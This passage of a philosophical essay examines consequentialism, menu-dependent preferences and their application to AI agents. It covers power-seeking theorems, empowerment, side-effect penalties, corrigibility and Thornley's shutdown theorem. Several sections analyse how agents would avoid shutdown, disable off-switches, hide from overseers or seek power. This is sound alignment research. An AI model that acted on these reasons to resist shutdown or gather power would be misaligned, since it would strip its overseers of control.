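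If the guest leaves the last apple only because taking it would embarrass her, we can describe the consequence as "an apple and embarrassment", without mentioning the menu. Embarrassment can occur in many other situations, so it can appear in many decision trees, and Hammond's argument applies. This description is inadequate if she would leave the last apple even when taking it wouldn't embarrass her and nobody would ever know. She then cares about not taking the last apple, and whether an apple is the last one depends on what else was in the basket.

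Fairness raises the same difficulty. Verbeek (2001), in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, treats consequentialism as a minimum requirement of instrumental rationality. He discusses the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, she still has one treat and two children, so if she looks only at what lies ahead, she has the same reason to toss a coin again. Verbeek argues that a consequentialist can't solve this by counting a treat given after a fair toss as a different outcome from a treat simply given. The difference lies in the past and a consequentialist looks only forward, so she can't describe outcomes in terms of fairness. Rather than conclude that the mother is irrational, Verbeek rejects consequentialist principles as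 requirements of rationality because they exclude fairness, guilt, disappointment and regret.

### Fixing the outcomes first

An agent is consequentialist if its ranking of acts and menus depends only on the outcomes they lead to. If we can choose the description of outcomes after seeing what the agent does, the triviality proof shows that every agent counts as consequentialist. Calling an agent consequentialist is informative only if we fix the description independently of the choices we want to explain. We might base the description on what the agent told us beforehand, what we know about its aims from other situations, or, like Broome, a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Each of these can be mistaken, but none guarantees that the agent will count as consequentialist.

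Suppose we decide, before watching the polite guest, to describe outcomes by what she eats and whether she leaves any of that fruit for the others. If she has refused the last apple and likes pears no better than apples, she should also refuse the last pear. She should take the last apple in the basket once the host mentions that there are more in the kitchen. If she takes the last pear, we were wrong about what she cares about. We could save the explanation by saying that she cares about leaving apples but not about leaving pears. Unless we have other evidence for this, though, we are adding the distinction only to fit her choices.

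Whether an agent counts as consequentialist can depend on how outcomes are described, even when nobody disputes what she does. The steak-eater who pays for a choice isn't consequentialist if outcomes are meals, because she values {steak, chicken} above {steak} but eats steak either way. She is consequentialist if an outcome also includes the number of dishes on offer. This second description could still be wrong, since it implies that, if she always eats steak, she would pay as much to add tofu to the menu as to add chicken.

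## AI agents that keep options open because options serve their goals

An AI agent may keep its options open without valuing options for their own sake. If people might switch off a robot on its way to fetch coffee, the robot has a reason to stop them, because it can't fetch anything once it is off. An agent with almost any other task has the same reason. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that a few things, such as survival, resources and information, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists keeping one's options open among these things, and suggests that many or all of them are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

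### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can't turn back. One leads to a single outcome, a. Behind the other, the agent can choose between b, c and d. We know it will get the best outcome it can, but we don't know how it ranks the outcomes.

There are 24 strict rankings of four outcomes. Six put a first and the other 18 put b, c or d first, so the agent takes the second door under three quarters of the rankings. This follows from a symmetry, since swapping a with b, c or d in any ranking that puts a first gives three rankings that favour the second door.

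We can also ask how well the agent will do on average. Let the utility of each outcome be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best of n outcomes is worth at most t only if all n of them are, which has probability tⁿ. The expected value of the best outcome is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − tⁿ) dt = n/(n + 1).

This gives 1/2 for the first door and 3/4 for the second. The agent also takes the second door with probability 3/4, because the chance that a is worse than the best of the other three outcomes equals the utility of that best outcome, which averages 3/4. In general the two measures differ. With two outcomes behind one door and three behind the other, the averages are 2/3 and 3/4, but the agent takes the door with three outcomes in 3/5 of cases.

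### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has finitely many states and actions, and each action in each state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

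From a state s, each policy produces a list f of how often the agent will visit every state, with later visits discounted. Let F(s) be the set of all the lists that the agent can bring about from s. The most it can achieve is

V\*(s) = max { Σₓ f(x) R(x) : f ∈ F(s) }.

This is the indirect utility ranking again. Each state works as a menu of possible futures, and the agent values it at the best of them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as an average of this value over many reward functions:

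Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V\*(s) − R(s).

The measure subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state has power 2/3 if the agent can stay there or move to a second state and stay there instead. If the agent must return after each visit to the second state, it can collect that state's reward only every other step, and the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

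Turner and colleagues use a symmetry condition to compare states without choosing particular rewards. F(s) "contains a copy" of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available from s′ into one available from s. The second door's menu {b, c, d} contains a copy of {a}, because swapping a with b turns {a} into {b}.

Having more options does not always make a choice better for most agents. Suppose an agent can either get a for certain or pick one of two lotteries. One lottery gives b with probability 0.7 and c with probability 0.3, and the other reverses these probabilities. Of the three agents that want exactly one of the outcomes, two prefer to pick a lottery. But of the three agents that are happy with any outcome except one, two prefer a.

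The theorems are about "most" reward functions, in a special sense. Any reward function, or probability distribution over reward functions, can be varied by permuting the rewards among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function or distribution, at least as many permutations satisfy the comparison as satisfy its reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much power as s′ for most reward functions. They also prove that going to the part of the environment with more options is optimal for most reward functions, provided that the agent can't reach either part another way.

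Another theorem concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent will not end up in any given state where it could stay forever, as long as other such states are available. Shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that gets eaten immediately reaches one final screen, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though few resemble the game's score.

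These results are not true by definition, because an agent does not always do best by going where it has more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are uniformly distributed, moving to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

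Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that act optimally and can see the whole state of a finite environment, and they stress that real trained systems are rarely optimal. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker assumption, retargetability, which means roughly that if we swap the utilities of two outcomes, the agent's choices change to match. Suppose the four outcomes behind the doors have utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent picks at random between the two best. Outcome a is among the two best in half of the 24 orders, and the agent then picks it half the time, so it still takes the second door in three quarters of cases. An agent that always picks the *worst* outcome also takes the second door in three quarters of cases. A system that imitates a person who always uses the first door does not, because changing the utilities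 doesn't change what it does.

### Whose goals are in the average?

Suppose again that the four outcomes have utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1, and give each of the 24 orders a weight of 1/24. The average value of a menu is then

V(A) = Σₛ (1/24) max { U(x, s) : x ∈ A },

where s runs over the orders. The first door is worth 2.5 on average and the second 3.75. This is exactly Kreps's additive form, with one subjective state for each order. Turner and colleagues' measure of power has the same form for menus of lotteries, because their rescaled lists of future visits are non-negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. So a ranking of menus by power always satisfies Kreps's axioms. When the outcomes are certain and the average treats them all alike, it also agrees with Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, which only counts options.

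But none of the 24 agents ranks menus in this way. Kreps's diner weighs tastes she may have this evening, while the average here is over goals designers might have given an agent. Each agent has one of these goals and knows which. An agent that likes a best values the first door at 4 and the second at 3, so it takes the first. Adding b to the menu {a} would make no difference to it. An agent that likes b best takes the second door, but it would also do so if c and d weren't there. All 24 agents value a menu at its best item. They satisfy preference for flexibility only in the sense that extra options do them no harm, and none would give up anything for an option it won't use.

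The average would be a sensible ranking of menus for someone else, such as an engineer who has to decide where to put an agent before learning its goal. It also helps an observer who doesn't know the goal predict which door the agent will take. But if the agent takes the second door, the observer would be wrong to conclude that it wanted a choice.

An agent values options when it is itself uncertain which one will serve its goal. Suppose it is looking for a parcel that is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, a, b, c and d. One door leads to a, and another leads to b, c and d. The agent will learn which box holds the parcel only after going through a door, so the first door is worth 1/4 to it and the second 3/4. A door that led only to b would be worth 1/4, so the agent would give something up to have c and d available too. It is still consequentialist, since it cares only about getting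 the parcel. Economists who study subjective learning consider agents of this kind. The same values apply to an agent that will be told to open one of the four boxes and wants to carry out the instruction.

An agent that is uncertain about its own later goals can also value options, but only if it wants those later goals to succeed. Suppose an agent wants b now but expects that it may want d by the time it chooses. If it judges the result by its present goal, it prefers the menu {b} to {b, c, d}, because it might choose d from the longer menu. For the same reason, Omohundro and Bostrom's followers include protecting one's present goals among the convergent instrumental goals. Such agents close off options to serve a goal, as a dieter does by avoiding the dessert list.

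### When every history is a different outcome

The two-door result depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose the agent presses one of three buttons after going through a door. The buttons behind the first door all deliver a, and those behind the second deliver b, c and d. If the agent cares only about what the buttons deliver, three quarters of the rankings favour the second door, as before.

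Suppose the agent may care about its whole history of actions and observations. Pressing the left button and getting a is then a different outcome from pressing the right button and getting a. There are six possible histories, three for each button. If we count every ranking of the six histories equally, exactly half favour each button, so the agent no longer tends to press the one that gives it more to choose from.

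The same holds for longer histories in any deterministic environment where the agent has the same k actions at every step. If there are T steps left, each first action leads to kᵀ⁻¹ different histories. Even the action that leads to shutdown does, because in the formal model an agent that has been shut down keeps choosing actions that have no effect. If utilities over histories are generic, meaning that the agent could value any history at any level regardless of how similar it is to others, they do not favour survival.

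The triviality proof about menu-dependent choice applies here too, so we can't predict what an agent will do if we know only that it maximises utility over histories. To predict that agents will keep their options open, we have to assume that they care about things they can reach in several ways and would lose if they were shut down.

The assumption seems reasonable for many agents people would want to build. Someone who buys a coffee robot wants coffee and doesn't care which sequence of motor commands produces it. But this is an assumption about the agent's goals, so instrumental convergence doesn't follow from the consistency of the agent's choices alone.

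### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that counting reward functions tells us much about actual agents. He distinguishes two readings of "most". On an internal reading, the permutations describe the agent's own uncertainty. But an agent that maximises its expected reward has already taken its uncertainty into account, so it has no further reason to care what it would do if its rewards were permuted. On an external reading, the claim is that designers or the training environment could easily have given the agent one of the permuted reward functions. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people build AI systems, and the theorems don't establish it.

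Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses his own values to illustrate the problem. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. If helping is behind the first door and the crimes are behind the second, three quarters of the permutations of these values make a crime the best option. Adding more crimes to the list can bring this share as close to one as we like. Yet a longer list doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, and his having these values isn't just luck.

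Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some permutations more likely than others. But they suspect it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. If so, real agents would be retargetable in the way their argument requires. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved. Neither side can settle the matter within the original model because it doesn't represent training.

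In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also offers some evidence that training gives modern systems better values than a random permutation would. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what would motivate a system acting on its own. Thorstad himself distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024.

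Another of his objections uses a thought experiment called the Dreamland Problem. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, we can make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reject it because an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, we can't infer much from the number of states, which the argument about shutdown relied on.

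Dreamland raises the problem of near-duplicates that critics found in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. A thousand ways to count sheep add little to an agent's choice, just as a thousand identical trains add little to a traveller's. A defender of the theorems could therefore reply as those critics did, by counting kinds of outcomes. If the first door leads to a thousand versions of a, and they are all equally good under every goal considered, then they count as one outcome and three quarters of the rankings favour the second door again. The argument against shutdown also survives if the outcomes an agent could bring about by staying on differ in ways that matter to its goal. But this reply concedes Thorstad's main point, because we have to know something about which differences agents care about before we can count kinds of outcomes.

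Thorstad's remaining objection is that people who worry about AI catastrophes need to show that many agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove only that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. An agent could want to keep some options open without being willing to do anything terrible to keep them.

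The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has studied what we can infer from few assumptions about an agent's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds support for only a few convergent tendencies: preserving options, preserving one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that taking power away from humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

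### How far we can rank options by power

Tarsney agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that agents tend to seek power, but thinks there is some truth in the idea. In his model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises the expected value of a utility function over these outcomes, rather than a sum of rewards over time. Each position in the tree gives the agent a menu of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow from there. The agent values a position as highly as the best lottery on its menu, regardless of its other current or past options. All of Tarsney's agents are therefore consequentialist, and he assumes they are certain that their utilities won't change.

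A random agent has a utility function drawn from some probability distribution. Tarsney requires only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities in advance, and gives no chance to utility functions that value all outcomes equally. He then proves what a random agent will do under four definitions of power:

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent is |
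|---|---|
| X's menu contains every lottery on Y's menu and others | More likely to choose X than Y |
| Every lottery on Y's menu is in the interior of X's menu | Almost certain to choose X |
| X's menu contains a relabelled copy of Y's menu and other lotteries | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X's menu contains a relabelled copy of Y's menu in its interior | More likely to choose X than Y |

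A lottery is in the interior of a menu if the menu also contains every lottery close enough to it. An agent at X can then shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so X is strictly better than Y for any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent will accept a small risk of a bad outcome for a chance to get to X instead of Y.

The result in the third row is weaker because an extra option may be useless to everyone who would otherwise prefer Y. In Tarsney's example, Y offers one lottery, which gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is Y's lottery with the first two probabilities swapped, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Everyone who prefers the first outcome to the second still chooses Y, and everyone with the opposite preference chooses X, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

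Survival often satisfies the definition in the first row. If a destroyed agent has the same effect on the world as one that does nothing, a surviving agent can get the lottery it would have got from being destroyed by doing nothing, and it can usually get others too. Free information also never removes a lottery from the menu, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

Real choices rarely fit any of these definitions, however, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney proves that no better definition could solve this problem completely. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can strike out one outcome and then gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can pick a favourite and gets that outcome with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. The values of the two positions depend on how demanding the agent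 is:

| | Strike out one outcome | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please mainly wants to get the best. If we don't know which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose. Any ranking that puts one of these positions above the other therefore predicts wrongly for some distributions of goals. A numerical average such as Turner and colleagues' ranks every pair of positions, but only after we have chosen a distribution. With independent uniform utilities, both positions are worth exactly 0.6.

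Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but he also considers agents that are averse to seeking power regardless of what it might achieve. This aversion could outweigh any benefit, so we could no longer be almost certain that a random agent would choose more power. He suggests that the weaker tendencies may survive, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. He calls such preferences "non-consequentialist", in scare quotes. Whether an agent with this aversion counts as consequentialist depends on whether outcomes include the process, as Sen's comprehensive outcomes do.

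The predictions are stronger when an agent has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. If a future AI system has a good chance of gaining such power and poor prospects without it, Tarsney's results give a reason to expect it to try, unless we know something about its goals that suggests otherwise. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he thinks they may be well aligned with ours. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

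If even the strongest agents live among many others that can resist them, we can conclude much less from the results. Seeking power is then risky, and an agent may have to give up things it would otherwise enjoy, such as a quiet private life. An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping that another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. They compete for power only when they want different toppings and nobody will give way.

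## AI agents whose objective refers to the options themselves

An agent that wants coffee keeps its options open only while they help it get coffee. Researchers have also designed agents whose objectives refer to the options directly. Some wanted an agent to have something sensible to do before anyone gave it a task. Others wanted to stop agents from destroying things their designers forgot to mention, or from leaving people with less control over their lives. Each of their formulas ranks menus, because it assigns a situation a number that depends on what someone could do from there.

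### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can reveal about what happens next. If A is the agent's action (or series of actions) and S′ is the state it leads to, the empowerment of state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the resulting state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise between its actions.

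If every action has one certain result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the resulting state, and H(S′) is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. As Salge and colleagues show in *Empowerment* (2013), E(s) is then the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so an agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. In a deterministic world, empowerment therefore ranks menus by size, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does.

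Near-duplicate options add nothing to empowerment if they lead to the same state. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 do the same thing. Jung, Polani and Stone explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) that its empowerment is 1 bit, because it has only two distinct things to do. A second identical train that takes the traveller to the same place at the same time therefore adds nothing, unless the description of the state records which train she took.

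In a noisy world, empowerment ranks menus of lotteries, and its ranking can violate ordinal submodularity. Suppose one button delivers outcome 1 or 2 at random, and another delivers 3 or 4. The result always reveals which button the agent pressed, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Adding a button that delivers 1 or 3 at random leaves empowerment at 1 bit. But if the agent also has a button that always delivers 4, adding the 1-or-3 button raises its empowerment from 1.17 to 1.27 bits. The 1-or-3 button is worthless on the smaller menu but valuable on the larger one, so we can't explain the ranking by possible future tastes in the way Kreps did.

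We can explain it in the way Gorno and Natenzon did, by an agent that values each menu by its worst state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, extend an earlier result to show that

E(s) = min_q max_p Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

Here p ranges over the lotteries over future states that the agent can bring about from s, and q over all lotteries. The sum measures how much worse an observer predicts the result by expecting q when the true lottery is p. The agent picks the p that makes this sum largest, and the observer chooses q to keep that maximum as low as possible. Each possible q serves as a subjective state.

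Ji and colleagues also distinguish *potential* empowerment, the control an agent could have from a state (as defined above), from *effective* empowerment, the control it actually exerts by behaving in a particular way. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. On a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that maximises potential empowerment goes to the top, where it has the most routes to choose from. An agent that maximises effective empowerment walks down a different route each time. Methods that train agents to acquire many distinct skills usually maximise effective empowerment, so the resulting agents don't preserve their options.

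Ji and colleagues ask whether empowerment helps an agent with whatever task it gets later. They draw a random reward for each state, treating all states alike, and average the expected reward of the agent's best skill over these draws. This average has Kreps's additive form, with a subjective state for each draw of rewards. When the environment has finitely many states, they prove that this average is at least about half the information that the agent's skills carry about its future state, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

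Despite this bound, the two rankings can disagree. Suppose one agent can reliably reach either of two places, while another can aim for any of three but misses 12 per cent of the time, ending up equally often in each of the other two. The reliable agent has an empowerment of 1 bit, and the other has 0.94. But if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the reliable agent can expect a reward of 0.67 and the other 0.71. With continuous states, the gap can be arbitrarily large. An agent may be able to reach any number of distinguishable states that all lie very close together, which gives it very high empowerment but almost no influence over any reward that varies smoothly.

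### Protecting options that are already there

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward function doesn't mention vases. To prevent this, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for leaving later tasks possible. Apart from a factor that depends on whether the current task is over, the extra reward in state s is

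r(s) = β Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s).

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, β is the importance of future tasks, and Vᵢ(s) is the best value the agent could get on task i starting from s. Each task is to reach some goal state, and Vᵢ(s) is lower the longer that takes. This is Kreps's additive form again, with one subjective state for each task. If the world is deterministic, all tasks are equally likely, and delay doesn't matter, it ranks menus by size.

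An agent with this reward wants to protect options from everyone, including the people who are using them. A person who eats lunch makes every future task involving that lunch impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing s with the state s′ that a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have led to. In a deterministic world, Vᵢ(s) becomes

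min { Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) }.

The agent now gets no credit for options that would have disappeared anyway. For a fixed default, the ranking still has Kreps's form, because capping a menu's highest value gives the same result as capping each item's value and then taking the highest.

An earlier method, attainable utility preservation, also penalises the agent for gaining options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and replace its ordinary reward R(s, a) with

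R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

To compare the three rankings, suppose the possible future tasks are to deliver a, b or c, and that doing nothing would leave a and b available. Each task counts for 1.

| Menu the agent leaves | Future tasks | Future tasks with a default | Attainable utility preservation |
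|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| {a, b} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {a} | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| {c} | 1 | 0 | −3 |

All three designs discourage the agent from destroying b. The first encourages it to acquire c, the second makes it indifferent to c, and the third discourages it from acquiring c, which violates preference for flexibility.

Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, because a penalty only on losses would let it avoid shutdown without penalty. If people will shut the agent down unless it acts, hiding from them would leave it able to earn more of every auxiliary reward than doing nothing would, which counts as a gain. In their gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms, the agent avoided side effects even when its auxiliary rewards were random, and five such rewards were enough.

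The simplest version of their agent still disabled its off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1 instead of 250. Versions that simulated several steps of inaction could compare staying on with being shut down. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* lists further limitations: someone has to calculate the best policy for every auxiliary reward, designers have no guidance on how large to make λ, and the method doesn't guarantee any limit on how often things go wrong.

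The choice of default also matters. At every step, Turner and colleagues ask what would happen if the agent stopped acting now. Suppose the agent opens a door to go to the shops, and the wind will blow over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by asking what would have happened if the agent had never acted. But an agent with this default that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have been destroyed without its help.

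### Counting what people can do

The options in these formulas belong to the agent. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should instead increase the power of the people around it. For each person h and each goal g that h might have, let C(h, g) be the probability that h would attain g, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

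I(h) = log₂ Σ_g C(h, g)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and they suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k, so for goals that are certain, the ranking is once more by size.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes that a person can bring about reliably. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. If the tosses have no outcomes in common, the sum with ζ = 2 is 2 for the first person and 4 × ¼ = 1 for the second, so their power is 1 bit and 0 bits respectively. Klyubin's measure would give both 1 bit.

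C(h, g) depends on how the system expects people to behave, and the system doesn't assume that they choose well. A longer menu can therefore leave them with less power. If someone always presses the right button when there are two clearly labelled ones, but does so only 40 per cent of the time when there are ten, the sum falls from 2 to 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. So this ranking can violate preference for flexibility too, for much the same reason that a real diner may dislike a long menu.

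To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I(h)),

which gives most weight to those with the least power. Let ξ = 1. Two people with four certain goals each give P = 1. If one of them has sixteen goals and the other only one, their powers still add up to 4 bits, but P falls to about −0.09.

A system with this kind of objective doesn't try to find out which goals people have. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* proposes a mixture, in which a system does more to preserve a person's options the less certain it is about what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans (2025)* applies empowerment to language-model assistants. It uses a language model's uncertainty to find key decision points and trains the assistant to help people reach them. User approval would be a poor substitute for such measures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed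 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

### Where the value of an option is

Agents with these objectives can be consequentialist. Suppose a robot maximises empowerment in a building where it can reach four rooms from the hall but only one room from the cellar. As long as nobody changes the building, the robot's location determines which rooms it can reach, so it has a utility function over locations, with 2 bits for the hall and 0 for the cellar. It prefers the hall to the cellar whatever other locations are available. If outcomes are locations, the robot is consequentialist and satisfies contraction consistency.

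Now somebody at the far end of the building locks three of the rooms. The hall looks the same, but it is now worth 0 bits. If outcomes are locations, the same outcome now has a different value, so the robot isn't consequentialist. To make it consequentialist, we have to include in the outcome what was possible from that location, for example by recording which doors were locked.

The triviality proof showed that we can make any agent look consequentialist if we can describe outcomes however we like. Here the redescription is much less suspicious, because whether a room is locked is a physical fact and the formula specifies in advance how much that matters. We can also test the formula. For example, if it is right, the robot will give up as much to keep two rooms open instead of one as to keep four open instead of two, and it won't care which rooms they are.

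If an objective uses a default, the description of the outcome must include what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For example, if an agent throws away somebody's lunch, the kitchen may end up in exactly the state it would be in if the person had eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the two cases differently because the lunch would have been available by default in only one of them.

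### Whether people could switch it off

The same issue divides people who want to build AI systems that are *corrigible*, meaning roughly that they let people switch them off or change their goals. Steven Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that an agent can't be corrigible if it cares only about the state of the world long after it has acted. Such an agent might aim for humans to be in control *ultimately*, but it could achieve this by taking control from them now and returning it much later. Byrnes wants it to care that humans *remain* in control, which isn't a fact about any one future state.

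He sketches an agent that scores each plan on the final number of paperclips and on how well the plan fits the idea of humans remaining in control, then picks a plan that does well on both. He doesn't claim to know how to make this work, and he leaves open how such an agent would behave in strange situations where the idea no longer clearly applies. One reader replied that earlier work on corrigibility had already used utility functions over whole histories, so a restriction to future states can't explain why that work failed. Others complained that the proposal was too vague to test and asked for a mathematical version, at least for a toy environment.

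Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes about which preferences are consequentialist. On this view, preferences over histories are still consequentialist, because a history is a consequence of what the agent does. But a preference for "humans could switch it off if they wanted" isn't, because that condition is counterfactual and concerns what would have happened if people had wanted something else. Suppose two laboratories each have an off-switch, only one of the switches works, and nobody presses either all year. An agent that only wants to shut down exactly when its switch is pressed has what it wants in both laboratories. It may even have a reason to stop people from pressing a broken switch.

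Byrnes replied that one can score complete histories and give low scores to those in which the AI disables the switch. The histories of the two laboratories differ because somebody cut a wire in one of them. The commenter accepted that this would keep the agent consequentialist but saw a difficulty if histories include the AI's own reasoning. If the best history contains an AI that follows some simple rule, then an AI that searches through many rules to find that one has already departed from the best history.

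Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a mathematical version of the counterfactual condition. Let f(S, waiting, OFF) be the state that follows S if the AI waits and a person then tells it to switch off. Nayebi defines

ButtonFunctional(S) = 1 if f(S, waiting, OFF) is a shutdown state, and 0 otherwise.

This condition describes what would happen if someone said "off", whether or not anyone ever does. But because f is fixed, the condition is also an ordinary function of the state S, like the number of rooms the robot can reach from the hall. So a consequentialist can care about a counterfactual condition, provided that the state description includes enough of the machinery.

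The function doesn't cover everything we mean by "if they wanted", because an AI could leave the switch alone and persuade people never to use it. Nayebi therefore adds a separate term that rewards telling the truth. The most heavily weighted term gives the agent +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting or shutting itself down without one. This term rewards waiting whatever it leads to, so we can call the whole agent consequentialist only if we include its own acts in the outcome. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, every optimal policy in a one-step game waits whenever it can.

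The term that protects the switch penalises any change in the probability that the switch works, just as attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses. Taken literally, the term would penalise an agent for repairing a broken switch, although Byrnes says a corrigible AI should do so.

### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to show why agents with ordinary preferences are hard to keep switchable. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the argument. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that somebody will press it, or make it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions:

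- *Menu-Independence.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y on one menu, it does so on every menu that contains both.
- *Transitivity.* Its preferences are transitive.
- *Monotonicity.* It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- *Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* Moving probability between things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- *Backward Induction.* It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now.
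- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* It doesn't care what it did to the button, only what followed.

Suppose the agent assigns a value of 10 to what it will get if nobody presses the button, and 4 to what it will get if somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of shutdown is 50 per cent, so that option is worth 7. Reducing the chance to 10 per cent is worth 9.4, and raising it to 90 per cent is worth 4.6. The agent therefore tries to prevent shutdown. If the two values were reversed, the agent would try to cause shutdown. According to the theorem, any agent that meets the assumptions and prefers one of the two prospects will interfere with the button.

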